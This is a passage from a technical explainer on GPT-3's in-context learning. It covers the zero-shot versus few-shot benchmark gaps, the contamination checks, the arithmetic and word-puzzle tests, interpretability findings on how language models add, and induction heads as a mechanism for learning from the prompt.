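Brown and colleagues averaged scores over 42 benchmarks for each of their eight models. Zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size and few-shot scores rose faster, so the gap between them widened. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from the prompt, but warned that the average was not a rigorous measure. The average must include many of the arithmetic and letter puzzles that OpenAI made up for the paper, because the results list only about 26 accuracy scores on existing benchmarks.

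Individual benchmarks vary a good deal. The table shows how many points each model gained between the zero-shot and few-shot settings.

| Benchmark | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Romanian to English | −0.8 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

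On Winogrande and LAMBADA, the gain from demonstrations grew with model size, the pattern Brown and colleagues described. On TriviaQA, the gain shrank by more than half at the largest size because the zero-shot score rose from 41.8% to 64.3%, leaving less room for improvement. In Romanian translation, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained more than GPT-3.

The gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores could also widen with model size for a simpler reason than better learning. Suppose demonstrations only fix the form of the answer, and that without them half of a model's correct answers are marked wrong because of their phrasing. A small model that knows 10% of the answers would go from 5% to 10%, a gain of 5 points. A large model that knows 40% would go from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 points. The large model gains more only because it knows more of the answers.

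On WebQuestions, larger models seem to have gained more from demonstrations because they knew more. Few-shot scores were between 2.9 and 4.2 times the zero-shot scores at all eight sizes, and the ratio was lowest for the largest model. On Winogrande, which has fixed answer options, the small models gained nothing and the largest gained 7.5 points. Larger models therefore do make better use of demonstrations on some tasks, but the average over 42 benchmarks mixes this with the effect of greater knowledge.

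### The dispute over the curves

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) wrote in *GPT-3*, a post published within days of the paper's release, that the benchmark results gave little sign of learning from examples. If GPT-3 learned a task as it went through the prompt, its score should keep rising as K increases, but most of the paper's graphs plotted scores against model size. Nostalgebraist found two that plotted scores against K. The one for SuperGLUE rose from zero examples to one and was then "a pretty flat line", with no error bars. The other, for a made-up word puzzle, was more impressive.

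nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and did not doubt that such models knew a great deal. The complaint was that few-shot prompts were a poor way to get at that knowledge. Matching BERT with a model hundreds of times larger was, if anything, an argument against prompting.

In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist went through the paper's graphs task by task. On WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD, PIQA (questions about everyday physical situations), OpenBookQA, ANLI and most of the reading tests, few-shot scores seemed to level off as models grew, and those still below the fine-tuned results looked unlikely to catch up. BoolQ, CB and WSC were too noisy to judge. COPA, ARC, Winogrande and many of the translation tasks looked more encouraging.

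A commenter replied that several of these graphs, including those for BoolQ, CB and the third round of ANLI, instead showed little or no progress up to 13 billion parameters and then an abrupt gain at 175 billion. If abilities can appear suddenly, flat results so far are no reason to expect that larger models won't improve. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise from too little data.

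Whether a score difference is more than luck depends partly on the number of test items. BoolQ's development set has 3,270 questions, so a score near 70% would typically vary by about 0.8 points depending on which questions were included. The four largest models had few-shot scores of 70.3%, 70.0%, 70.2% and 77.5%, and the rise to 77.5% is far too big to come from that variation. CB has only 56 items, so its jump from 66.1% to 82.1% amounts to nine more correct answers, which could well be mostly luck. On the third round of ANLI, GPT-3 scored about 7 points above chance, and Brown and colleagues estimated the noise at 1.2 points. The choice of demonstrations also adds some variation, but probably not much for the largest model. In a second run with different random examples, its score went from 72.9% to 71.5% on RTE and from 75.0% to 76.9% on WSC.

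The commenter was therefore right that some of the jumps were real. It is harder to say how abrupt they were, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest. The jumps also don't address the original complaint about K. On BoolQ, the largest model scored 60.5% with no demonstrations, 76.7% with one and 77.5% with 32, so almost all of the gain came from the first demonstration.

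The academic reviewers similarly disagreed about novelty. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Brown and colleagues called it "definitely novel" that a large network could do a language task without fine-tuning, and recommended the paper for the best paper award. Another found the method impressive but "not novel per se", because GPT-2 had already used it. A third thought that either these models could reach a surprising level of reasoning by processing data, or the tests were no longer good enough. The most critical reviewer saw few scientific insights, and asked whether the flattening of the performance curve as examples were added meant that GPT-3 would reach its limit at around 100 examples (K = 100). The conference's summary review said the novelty lay in the strong zero-shot and few-shot results across such different tasks, but described the contribution as largely engineering.

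In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled two years later that the paper had met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" and that the consensus was disappointment. Gwern had argued for scaling from early on, and the NeurIPS reviews were much warmer than this account suggests. In a later review of the original post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including the view that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. But nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that the paper was about as uninteresting as could be, and admitted assuming that nobody, including OpenAI, would want to use few-shot prompts in practice.

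### Had GPT-3 already seen the test questions?

Much of GPT-3's training text came from the web, and so did many of the benchmarks. If a test question and its answer were in the training text, the model can answer correctly from memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from the training data before training. Their program searched the data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark's test or development set. It deleted each match along with 200 characters on either side, and dropped a document if this cut it into more than ten pieces. It ignored runs found in more than ten documents, which were mostly legal boilerplate and common phrases. Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books. The team found the bug after training, when training GPT-3 again would have cost too much.

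The GPT-3 paper therefore measured, after training, how much this overlap had affected the scores. For each benchmark, an item was marked "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document. The run was 8 to 13 words long for ordinary benchmarks, depending on the typical length of the items. The paper then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining clean items with its score on the full benchmark. If GPT-3 had been relying on memory, the clean score should be lower.

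The check for overlap with the training data flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed when only unflagged items were counted. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, with 43% of its passages flagged, and its score went from 86.4% to 86.0% without them. More than 90% of items in DROP, SQuAD and QuAC were flagged, but the team inspected matches by hand and found that the training text contained the passages, not the questions or answers. The team left out several benchmarks, including four based on Wikipedia, because almost no unflagged items remained.

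Brown and colleagues marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk because some test items may have been in the training data. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 82.3% overall, 89.9% on these "dirty" items and 79.3% on clean ones. The best earlier result was 79.4%, so GPT-3's apparent record depends on the dirty items. However, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, even though it had much less capacity to memorise. Brown and colleagues thought the dirty items were probably easier, but could not prove it. For Winograd, they found 132 of the 273 puzzles in the training text, in a different format from the prompt. The score fell from 88.6% to 86.2% on clean items.

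The PIQA case also shows the main weakness of the method, which is that clean and dirty items can differ in difficulty. A lower clean score therefore doesn't prove memorisation, and if the clean items are easier, the scores can be equal even when the model has memorised the dirty ones. Brown and colleagues considered it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out on so many benchmarks at once. The check also looks only for matching words, so it would miss a paraphrased question on a web page. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version mentioned the bug only in the appendix.

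Contamination is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the effect of demonstrations, because the test items are the same at every K. The benchmarks with large gains also did well in the contamination check, which flagged none of the Winogrande items and 1% of Natural Questions. It flagged about a fifth of WebQuestions, but GPT-3 scored 41.5% with or without the flagged items.

### The gap in instruction-tuned and reasoning models

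GPT-3 had only been trained to continue text, so a zero-shot prompt had to look like text that an answer would naturally follow. Developers soon changed this with instruction tuning, in which a model is fine-tuned on many different tasks written as requests. Google's FLAN (2021) and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) were early examples. Models trained this way tend to answer questions and translate on request without a demonstration, which GPT-3 often needed.

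Developers train reasoning models further, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to make them write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 92.2 F1 on DROP with three demonstrations in the prompt, compared with 36.5 for few-shot GPT-3 and 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system of 2020. At least on this benchmark, the gap that nostalgebraist had thought unlikely to close has closed, although this took a good deal of further training as well as scale.

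Guo and colleagues advise against giving DeepSeek-R1 examples, the reverse of what GPT-3's scores would suggest. They wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommended describing the problem directly and stating the output format. They made the remark in their list of limitations and gave no scores to show how large the effect is.

It does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five levels from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Its accuracy was 76.8% with no examples, 81.1% with five, peaked at 91.3% with 30, and was 82.6% with 50. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 71.3% with no examples and 68.8% with five, peaked at 86.6% with 40, and scored 81.7% with 50.

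The instructions in this test already listed the five labels and specified the output format, so the examples must have added something else. They may have shown where the people who labelled the reviews drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", which a model cannot work out by reasoning about a review. Mathematics problems don't depend on a convention of this kind, so examples may only hinder the model there.

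The peak at 30 examples is weak evidence that 30 is the best number. Huang and Wang used a single random set of examples for each value of K, so the fall at 50 could come from the particular reviews in that set. They also chose the best K by its score on the test reviews, which biases the 91.3% upward. Still, every value of K they tried beat the zero-shot score for DeepSeek-R1. Both papers tested models that have since been replaced, and the best number of examples may well be different for newer ones.

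## Tasks invented to test learning from the prompt

When demonstrations raise a benchmark score, the score doesn't show whether the model learned something new from them or only used them to identify which existing skill to apply. GPT-3 plainly learned Romanian during training, but most benchmarks are less clear because the training text is too large and varied to rule out earlier practice. Brown and colleagues therefore made up tasks that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen before, including arithmetic problems, word puzzles and invented words to use in a sentence. They also collected old exam questions about analogies, which they considered unusual enough to serve the same purpose.

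### Arithmetic

Each of the ten arithmetic tests has 2,000 random problems, and only an exactly correct answer counts. Each few-shot prompt includes 50 solved problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model in all three settings, and for the 13-billion-parameter model in the few-shot setting.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | 13 billion, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
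| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
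| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.05 |
| Three one-digit numbers, as in 6+(4*8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 9.95 |

The number of digits in each arithmetic task's name is a maximum. Brown and colleagues drew each number at random from a range starting at zero, so one of their "four-digit" problems is 9923 plus 617. About a fifth of the five-digit problems include at least one shorter number. GPT-3 got 9 to 10% of the five-digit problems right, and some of those may be the easier ones with shorter numbers.

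Few-shot accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% in the second-largest model to 80.4% in the largest. The change probably looks more sudden than it was because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 44% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 8.5% of the time. At 93% per digit, it will get about 80% of answers right, so roughly doubling the accuracy per digit makes the score more than nine times higher.

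Some models did worse with 50 examples than with one. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with 50. Scores for the next two smaller models also fell between one example and 50.

The arithmetic questions state the operation in words, so GPT-3 didn't need examples to learn that "plus" means addition. Yet a single example raised its score on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, and going from one example to 50 nearly tripled its score on five-digit addition. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, is important for getting the sums right. Critics soon asked why a model that could add would need 50 examples.

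### The check for memorised sums

Some of these sums might have appeared, with their answers, in GPT-3's training text. To check, Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 problems, and a similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. They also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. They took this as evidence that it was calculating the answers rather than looking them up in a memorised table.

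The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it would miss, for example, a receipt that lists two prices and their total. Brown and colleagues also reported no search for two-digit problems, which are easier to memorise because there are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers below 100, compared with a million for numbers below 1,000. Memorisation could explain a perfect score on two-digit addition, but it is a much less likely explanation for 80% on three-digit addition.

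A forgotten carry is also weaker evidence of calculation than it seems, because a model that had memorised only the 100 sums of two single digits could make the kind of mistake that Brown and colleagues described. Given 556 plus 497, which makes 1,053, it could add each column separately to get 9, 14 and 13, keep the last digit of each and answer 943.

A model that never carried would do much worse than GPT-3 on addition. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, so without carrying, a model could get at most 55% of two-digit sums right, and about 30% of three-digit sums. GPT-3 scored 100% and 80.4%, so it must usually have produced the right carry somehow.

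### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested for a subtler influence of the training text: whether a model does better on problems with numbers that are common in that text than with rarer ones. Since GPT-3's training text was not public, they used three smaller models from the research group EleutherAI, which had released both the models and their 800-gigabyte training set, the Pile. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights.

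They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then gave the models 5,000 addition and 5,000 multiplication problems. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Their main measure was a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With 2 to 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88 to 91% of the additions and 36 to 43% of the multiplications right. Razeghi and colleagues ranked the problems by how often the first number appeared in the Pile. Accuracy was higher on problems with frequent numbers than on those with rare ones, by 15 to 17 percentage points in addition and 71 to 78 in multiplication. Even the "rare" numbers typically appeared millions of times. The gaps were larger still when they counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer.

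They argued that a model that had learned arithmetic should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, and that searching the training text for exact sums, as the GPT-3 paper did, is not enough to rule out the text's influence. But they made no causal claim and acknowledged that other factors could be involved. One likely factor is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. Even a model that does calculate could be less accurate with rarer numbers if training gave it a less precise internal representation of them.

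The result also applies only partly to GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, so its accuracy there could not differ between common and rare numbers. A large difference is possible on two-digit multiplication, where it scored 29.2%.

In a variation on the test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so that GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. With 16 examples, it got 26% of the additions and 11% of the multiplications right. GPT-J could add the numbers when the question named the operation, so most of its addition errors with "#" probably came from failing to identify the operation.

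Another of their results weakens a common argument for learning from the prompt. GPT-J got 1.6% of the ordinary additions right with no examples and 88.2% with two. Two solved sums can't teach a model to add, so a model can score near zero without examples even if it already has the skill.

### How language models add

To study how models add, researchers have also examined and altered the networks' internal activity. A common method is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on one problem, replaces one component's activity with its activity from a different problem, and measures how much the answer changes. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, so this evidence comes from other models.

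Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied the method to GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons (single units in the network) per layer in the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely as the answer. For 226 minus 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor recall whole sums.

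Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more structure in GPT-J, Pythia and a slightly newer Llama. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the number of steps around the circle. On the ten-step circle, 7 is seven tenths of the way round. Adding 8 moves the position another eight tenths, past the starting point to five tenths, which gives 5, the last digit of 15. The 100-step circle gives the last two digits in the same way. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed this representation from GPT-J, its addition got worse by about as much as when they removed everything the model represented about the number at that point. They could not isolate the step that combines two numbers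 into their sum, and they thought a model might use this method alongside others.

These two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 could be part of either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A review of the paper describes one component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This memorised fact applies to any sum with those last digits.

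The most direct evidence on forgotten carries comes from *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity tracks a continuous quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

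Errors tend to occur when the potential is close to a whole number. If the true value is 1.02 and the model estimates 0.98, the model will miss a carry. An estimate that is too high can add a carry that should not be there. Wen and colleagues inferred the model's carries from its answers, assuming that it usually adds the columns correctly, and they ran a separate check that supported this. A missed carry in Qwen3-4B therefore seems to be an error in an approximate calculation. GPT-3 may have made its carry errors in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

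Arithmetic still has something in common with memorisation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights that it used most for reciting memorised text. Recitation fell to 3–16% of its original level and scores on mathematics tests fell to 66–74% of theirs, while logical reasoning barely changed. In one word problem, the altered model wrote out the same reasoning as before but gave 220 as the sum of 20, 80 and 160. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether precise calculation depends on narrow, specialised parts of the weights.

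*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, published in 2026, still describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem, so whether they calculate or recall answers remains partly unsettled. But demonstrations are unlikely to teach addition, because Nikankin and colleagues deliberately used prompts with no examples and found that the models' weights already contained what they needed to add. GPT-3's arithmetic scores are therefore better evidence of what it learned in training than of what it learned from the prompt.

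### Word puzzles

The word puzzles are a better test because their rules are more artificial. Brown and colleagues used five methods to distort 10,000 common English words of 5 to 14 letters, then had GPT-3 restore them. Each few-shot prompt included 100 examples.

| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
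| Scrambled, except the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt = opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Cycled letters | lyinevitab = inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Scrambled, except the first and last letters | criroptuon = corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reversed | stcejbo = objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Word-scrambling puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look, because it processes tokens rather than letters, with no indication of how each token is spelled. A scrambled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, perhaps "ly", "inev" and "itab". To restore it, the model must have learned from other text which letters each fragment contains. It then has to search for a real word that fits, since the scrambling rule doesn't determine the original.

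Inserting symbols removes much of this difficulty, because punctuation or a space between every two letters mostly makes the letters separate tokens, and they are already in the right order. That probably helps explain why GPT-3 did best on this puzzle. None of the eight models could restore reversed words. That task requires only reading backwards, not searching, so the main obstacle was probably spelling.

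Some scores were slightly inflated by trivial puzzles, such as reversing a palindrome like "kayak" or unscrambling a word that had come out almost unchanged. Among the harder anagrams, GPT-3 solved about half of the 327 that the overlap check flagged and 13.8% of the rest. In a second run with different random examples, no few-shot score changed by more than a point.

### The in-context learning curve

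Brown and colleagues used the symbol puzzle for their best-known graph, an in-context learning curve that plots accuracy against K. This graph impressed nostalgebraist more than the flat SuperGLUE curve did. Results for three of the models show the graph's general shape.

| Model size | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.00 | 1.18 | 4.18 |
| 13 billion | 0.89 | 6.62 | 27.3 |
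| 175 billion | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with model size, and adding a written instruction also helped. Brown and colleagues described the larger models' curves as steeper and concluded that those models make better use of information in the prompt. For the two largest models, the difference comes mostly from the first example, which added 37 points for the 175-billion-parameter model and 6 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The next 99 examples added about 21 points for each.

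On many SuperGLUE tasks, most of the gain came from the first example, as one would expect if examples mainly show the format of the answer. GPT-3's gain of another 22 points from further examples on the symbol puzzle is harder to explain this way, because one example already shows that the answer is an ordinary word.

### Whether GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt

Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". GPT-3 could hardly do the tasks without examples, and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, although the researchers could not confirm that the training data contained none. They were more cautious when discussing limitations. They placed tasks on a spectrum from those a model only has to recognise to those it learns from scratch, and put word scrambling near the learned-from-scratch end.

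The low zero-shot scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All five puzzles came with the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word". This describes the symbol puzzle poorly, since its letters are already in order, and it doesn't mention reversing anything. GPT-3 may have failed partly because the instruction didn't make the task clear. It could also have had the skill despite scoring near zero, as GPT-J did with addition, where it scored 1.6%.

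Word jumbles and anagrams are popular puzzles, so GPT-3 had probably seen some in training. Putting symbols between every letter is less common, but people do space out or punctuate words for emphasis. If so, the examples in the prompt would have helped GPT-3 find a familiar pattern. Later researchers tried to exclude this possibility by testing models on rules altered to contradict what they had seen in training.

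A hundred solved puzzles can show that the symbols should be removed, but they can't show how to spell words that appear in none of them, so GPT-3 must have learned spelling in training. GPT-3 got less than 1% of reversed words right, though a hundred examples make that rule just as clear, which suggests that the examples couldn't supply the missing skill there either. At most, then, GPT-3 learned from the prompt a new way to combine skills it already had.

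### Analogies and made-up words

The analogy test has 374 questions of a kind the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included until 2005. Each question gives a pair of words, such as "audacious" and "boldness", and asks which of five other pairs has the same relationship. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with 20. The average college applicant scored 57%, and random guessing would score 20%.

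With this many questions, chance alone would typically shift a score by about 2.5 points, so GPT-3's few-shot lead over the average applicant is probably real. Only the largest model gained much from examples. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% without them and 53.5% with 20. The test depends heavily on vocabulary, and a model can learn little about the words in one analogy from 20 other solved ones. As with the standard benchmarks, the examples probably helped GPT-3 apply knowledge it had gained in training.

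For the last test, Brown and colleagues invented six words, defined each one and wrote an example sentence for the first. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for the other five. To do a "farduddle" was to jump up and down very fast, and GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The researchers published every answer and made no second attempts, but they had no scoring rule. They judged the sentences themselves and considered all five correct or at least plausible. The weakest was for "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote that some people "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then went out for ice cream.

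Five sentences are too few to establish how reliably GPT-3 does this. They do show more clearly than the other tests that it used new information from the prompt, because it could not have gotten the meaning of "farduddle" anywhere else. But GPT-3 could have learned in training how to use a word after seeing its definition, since dictionaries and textbooks are full of definitions followed by example sentences. In that case, it took only the word's meaning from the prompt.

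## The case that GPT-3 learned how to learn

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's use of prompts as meta-learning, or learning how to learn. On the strongest reading, predicting text taught GPT-3 a general procedure for learning new tasks from examples. In 2020 the main evidence for this was test scores. Researchers have since worked out several ways a network with fixed weights can learn from its input, though mostly in models far smaller than GPT-3.

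### The two loops

Brown and colleagues pictured training and prompting as an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is pre-training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the prediction loss over a very large number of texts s:

θ* = argmin_θ E_s [ −Σᵢ log p_θ(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) ]

E_s is the average over the training texts, and argmin_θ picks the weights that make this average smallest. (In practice, training only gets close.) The inner loop takes place within a single text. For a prompt with K demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) and a new input x, the model gives an answer y the probability

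p_θ*(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

The weights stay at θ* throughout.

The outer loop can favour adaptation because some training texts repeat a task. A model reading a list of English words with their French equivalents will predict the tenth line better if it has picked up the pattern by the third, and the gradient updates strengthen whatever made that possible.

Earlier meta-learning methods had a more explicit inner loop. A well-known one is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. With a single step of size α, its two loops are:

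θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; examples of the task)

θ* = argmin_θ E_tasks [ L(θ′; other items from the same task) ]

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. MAML's inner loop is designed to learn. Programmers wrote its update rule, the weights change at test time, and the outer loop directly rewards starting weights that adapt well. GPT-3's developers wrote no such rule for learning from a prompt. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) note in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that the inner procedure of in-context learning is only implicit in the model's weights.

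The two-loop picture therefore does not specify what happens in the inner loop. A model that already knew how to translate and recognised the French word list as translation would fit the same formulas. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that their terms "are intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training, and that "meta-learning" covers both.

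Many readers took the word in the stronger sense anyway. The paper gave them some reason to, suggesting that larger models might be "more proficient meta-learners". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) warned that the term has a controversial implication, that the model learns a new ability rather than locating one it already has.

### Early statements of the stronger reading

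Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for the stronger reading in a newsletter summary of the GPT-3 paper. He argued that language is so varied that predicting it well requires adapting to the text at hand, so a good enough language model will already be a meta-learner. It should then need only a few examples to do a new task, without the gradient steps that the meta-learning method MAML takes. Shah considered GPT-3 a powerful demonstration that ordinary training on diverse tasks could produce general reasoning abilities.

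The argument gives a good reason to expect some adaptation. It doesn't show that the model learns new tasks, because a model could also predict varied text well by storing thousands of tasks and quickly identifying the right one. Shah's summary described the model as learning which task it is supposed to perform, and that fits either account.

Gwern Branwen, who tried GPT-3 in June 2020, went further. Gwern wrote that the real model is the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes between input and output. In this view, the stored weights work more like a compiler, a program that builds other programs. Each prompt produces new activations, which may be able to do tasks the network has never done before, and a longer prompt is more like further training.

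The activations do depend on the prompt, but this is also true of a network that only recognises familiar tasks. The claim about new tasks therefore needs separate evidence. Gwern's evidence was mostly GPT-3's writing, including poems and parodies, which showed a wide range of abilities but not where they came from.

### How an induction head works

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and revises it in every layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. Most transformers also have a small network in each layer, called an MLP, that processes each token's vector separately.

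An induction head is an attention head that helps to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the name "Nadia Petrov" and later the word "Nadia" again, and each word is one token. The model can predict "Petrov" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the one after it. The vector for "Petrov" now records that the token before it was "Nadia".
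2. At the second "Nadia", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query that matches any token that came after "Nadia". The key for "Petrov" matches.
3. The induction head copies information from "Petrov" to the current position, which raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next.

The mechanism requires two layers because an attention head compares only the contents of two vectors, and before the first step, the vector for "Petrov" contains nothing that connects it to "Nadia".

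The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must make the model more likely to predict that token next.

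### Evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the prediction loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This measure is broader than Brown and colleagues' few-shot scores because it covers any benefit from earlier text.

The loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their loss difference never rose much.

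Two things that happen together could have a common cause, so the researchers also experimented on the models directly. They changed the design so that each key could include information about the preceding token, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the same jump in in-context learning, and larger models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed attention heads from trained models one at a time and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

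The evidence was weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had no removal tests for their full-scale models and relied mainly on timing. They considered it possible that other combinations of heads form in the same period and produce much of the in-context learning. Later removal tests covered somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions of made-up token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but based on the same principle. Researchers have also proposed another type, function-vector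 heads, as the main mechanism, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two.

Exact copying would explain few of GPT-3's results, because a test item is rarely identical to a demonstration. But some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched similar items. One linked words to their translations in English, French and German. Another handled lines that each followed one of four templates and ended in a number identifying the template. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", another month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to lines with the matching template.

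This is close to a few-shot classification prompt. The head finds the most similar demonstrations and makes their label more likely, a method statisticians call nearest neighbours. The label could be an arbitrary number assigned only in the prompt, so the model takes something new from the prompt. Its ability to recognise "January" and "April" as the same kind of word comes from training.

Another result is some evidence against the claim that larger models learn better from context. After the jump, the loss difference was about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer, regardless of size. Large models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same reduction may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Average loss on ordinary text is also a different measure from few-shot accuracy,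 so GPT-3 could still have gained more from demonstrations than smaller models did.

### Transformers that fit a function from examples

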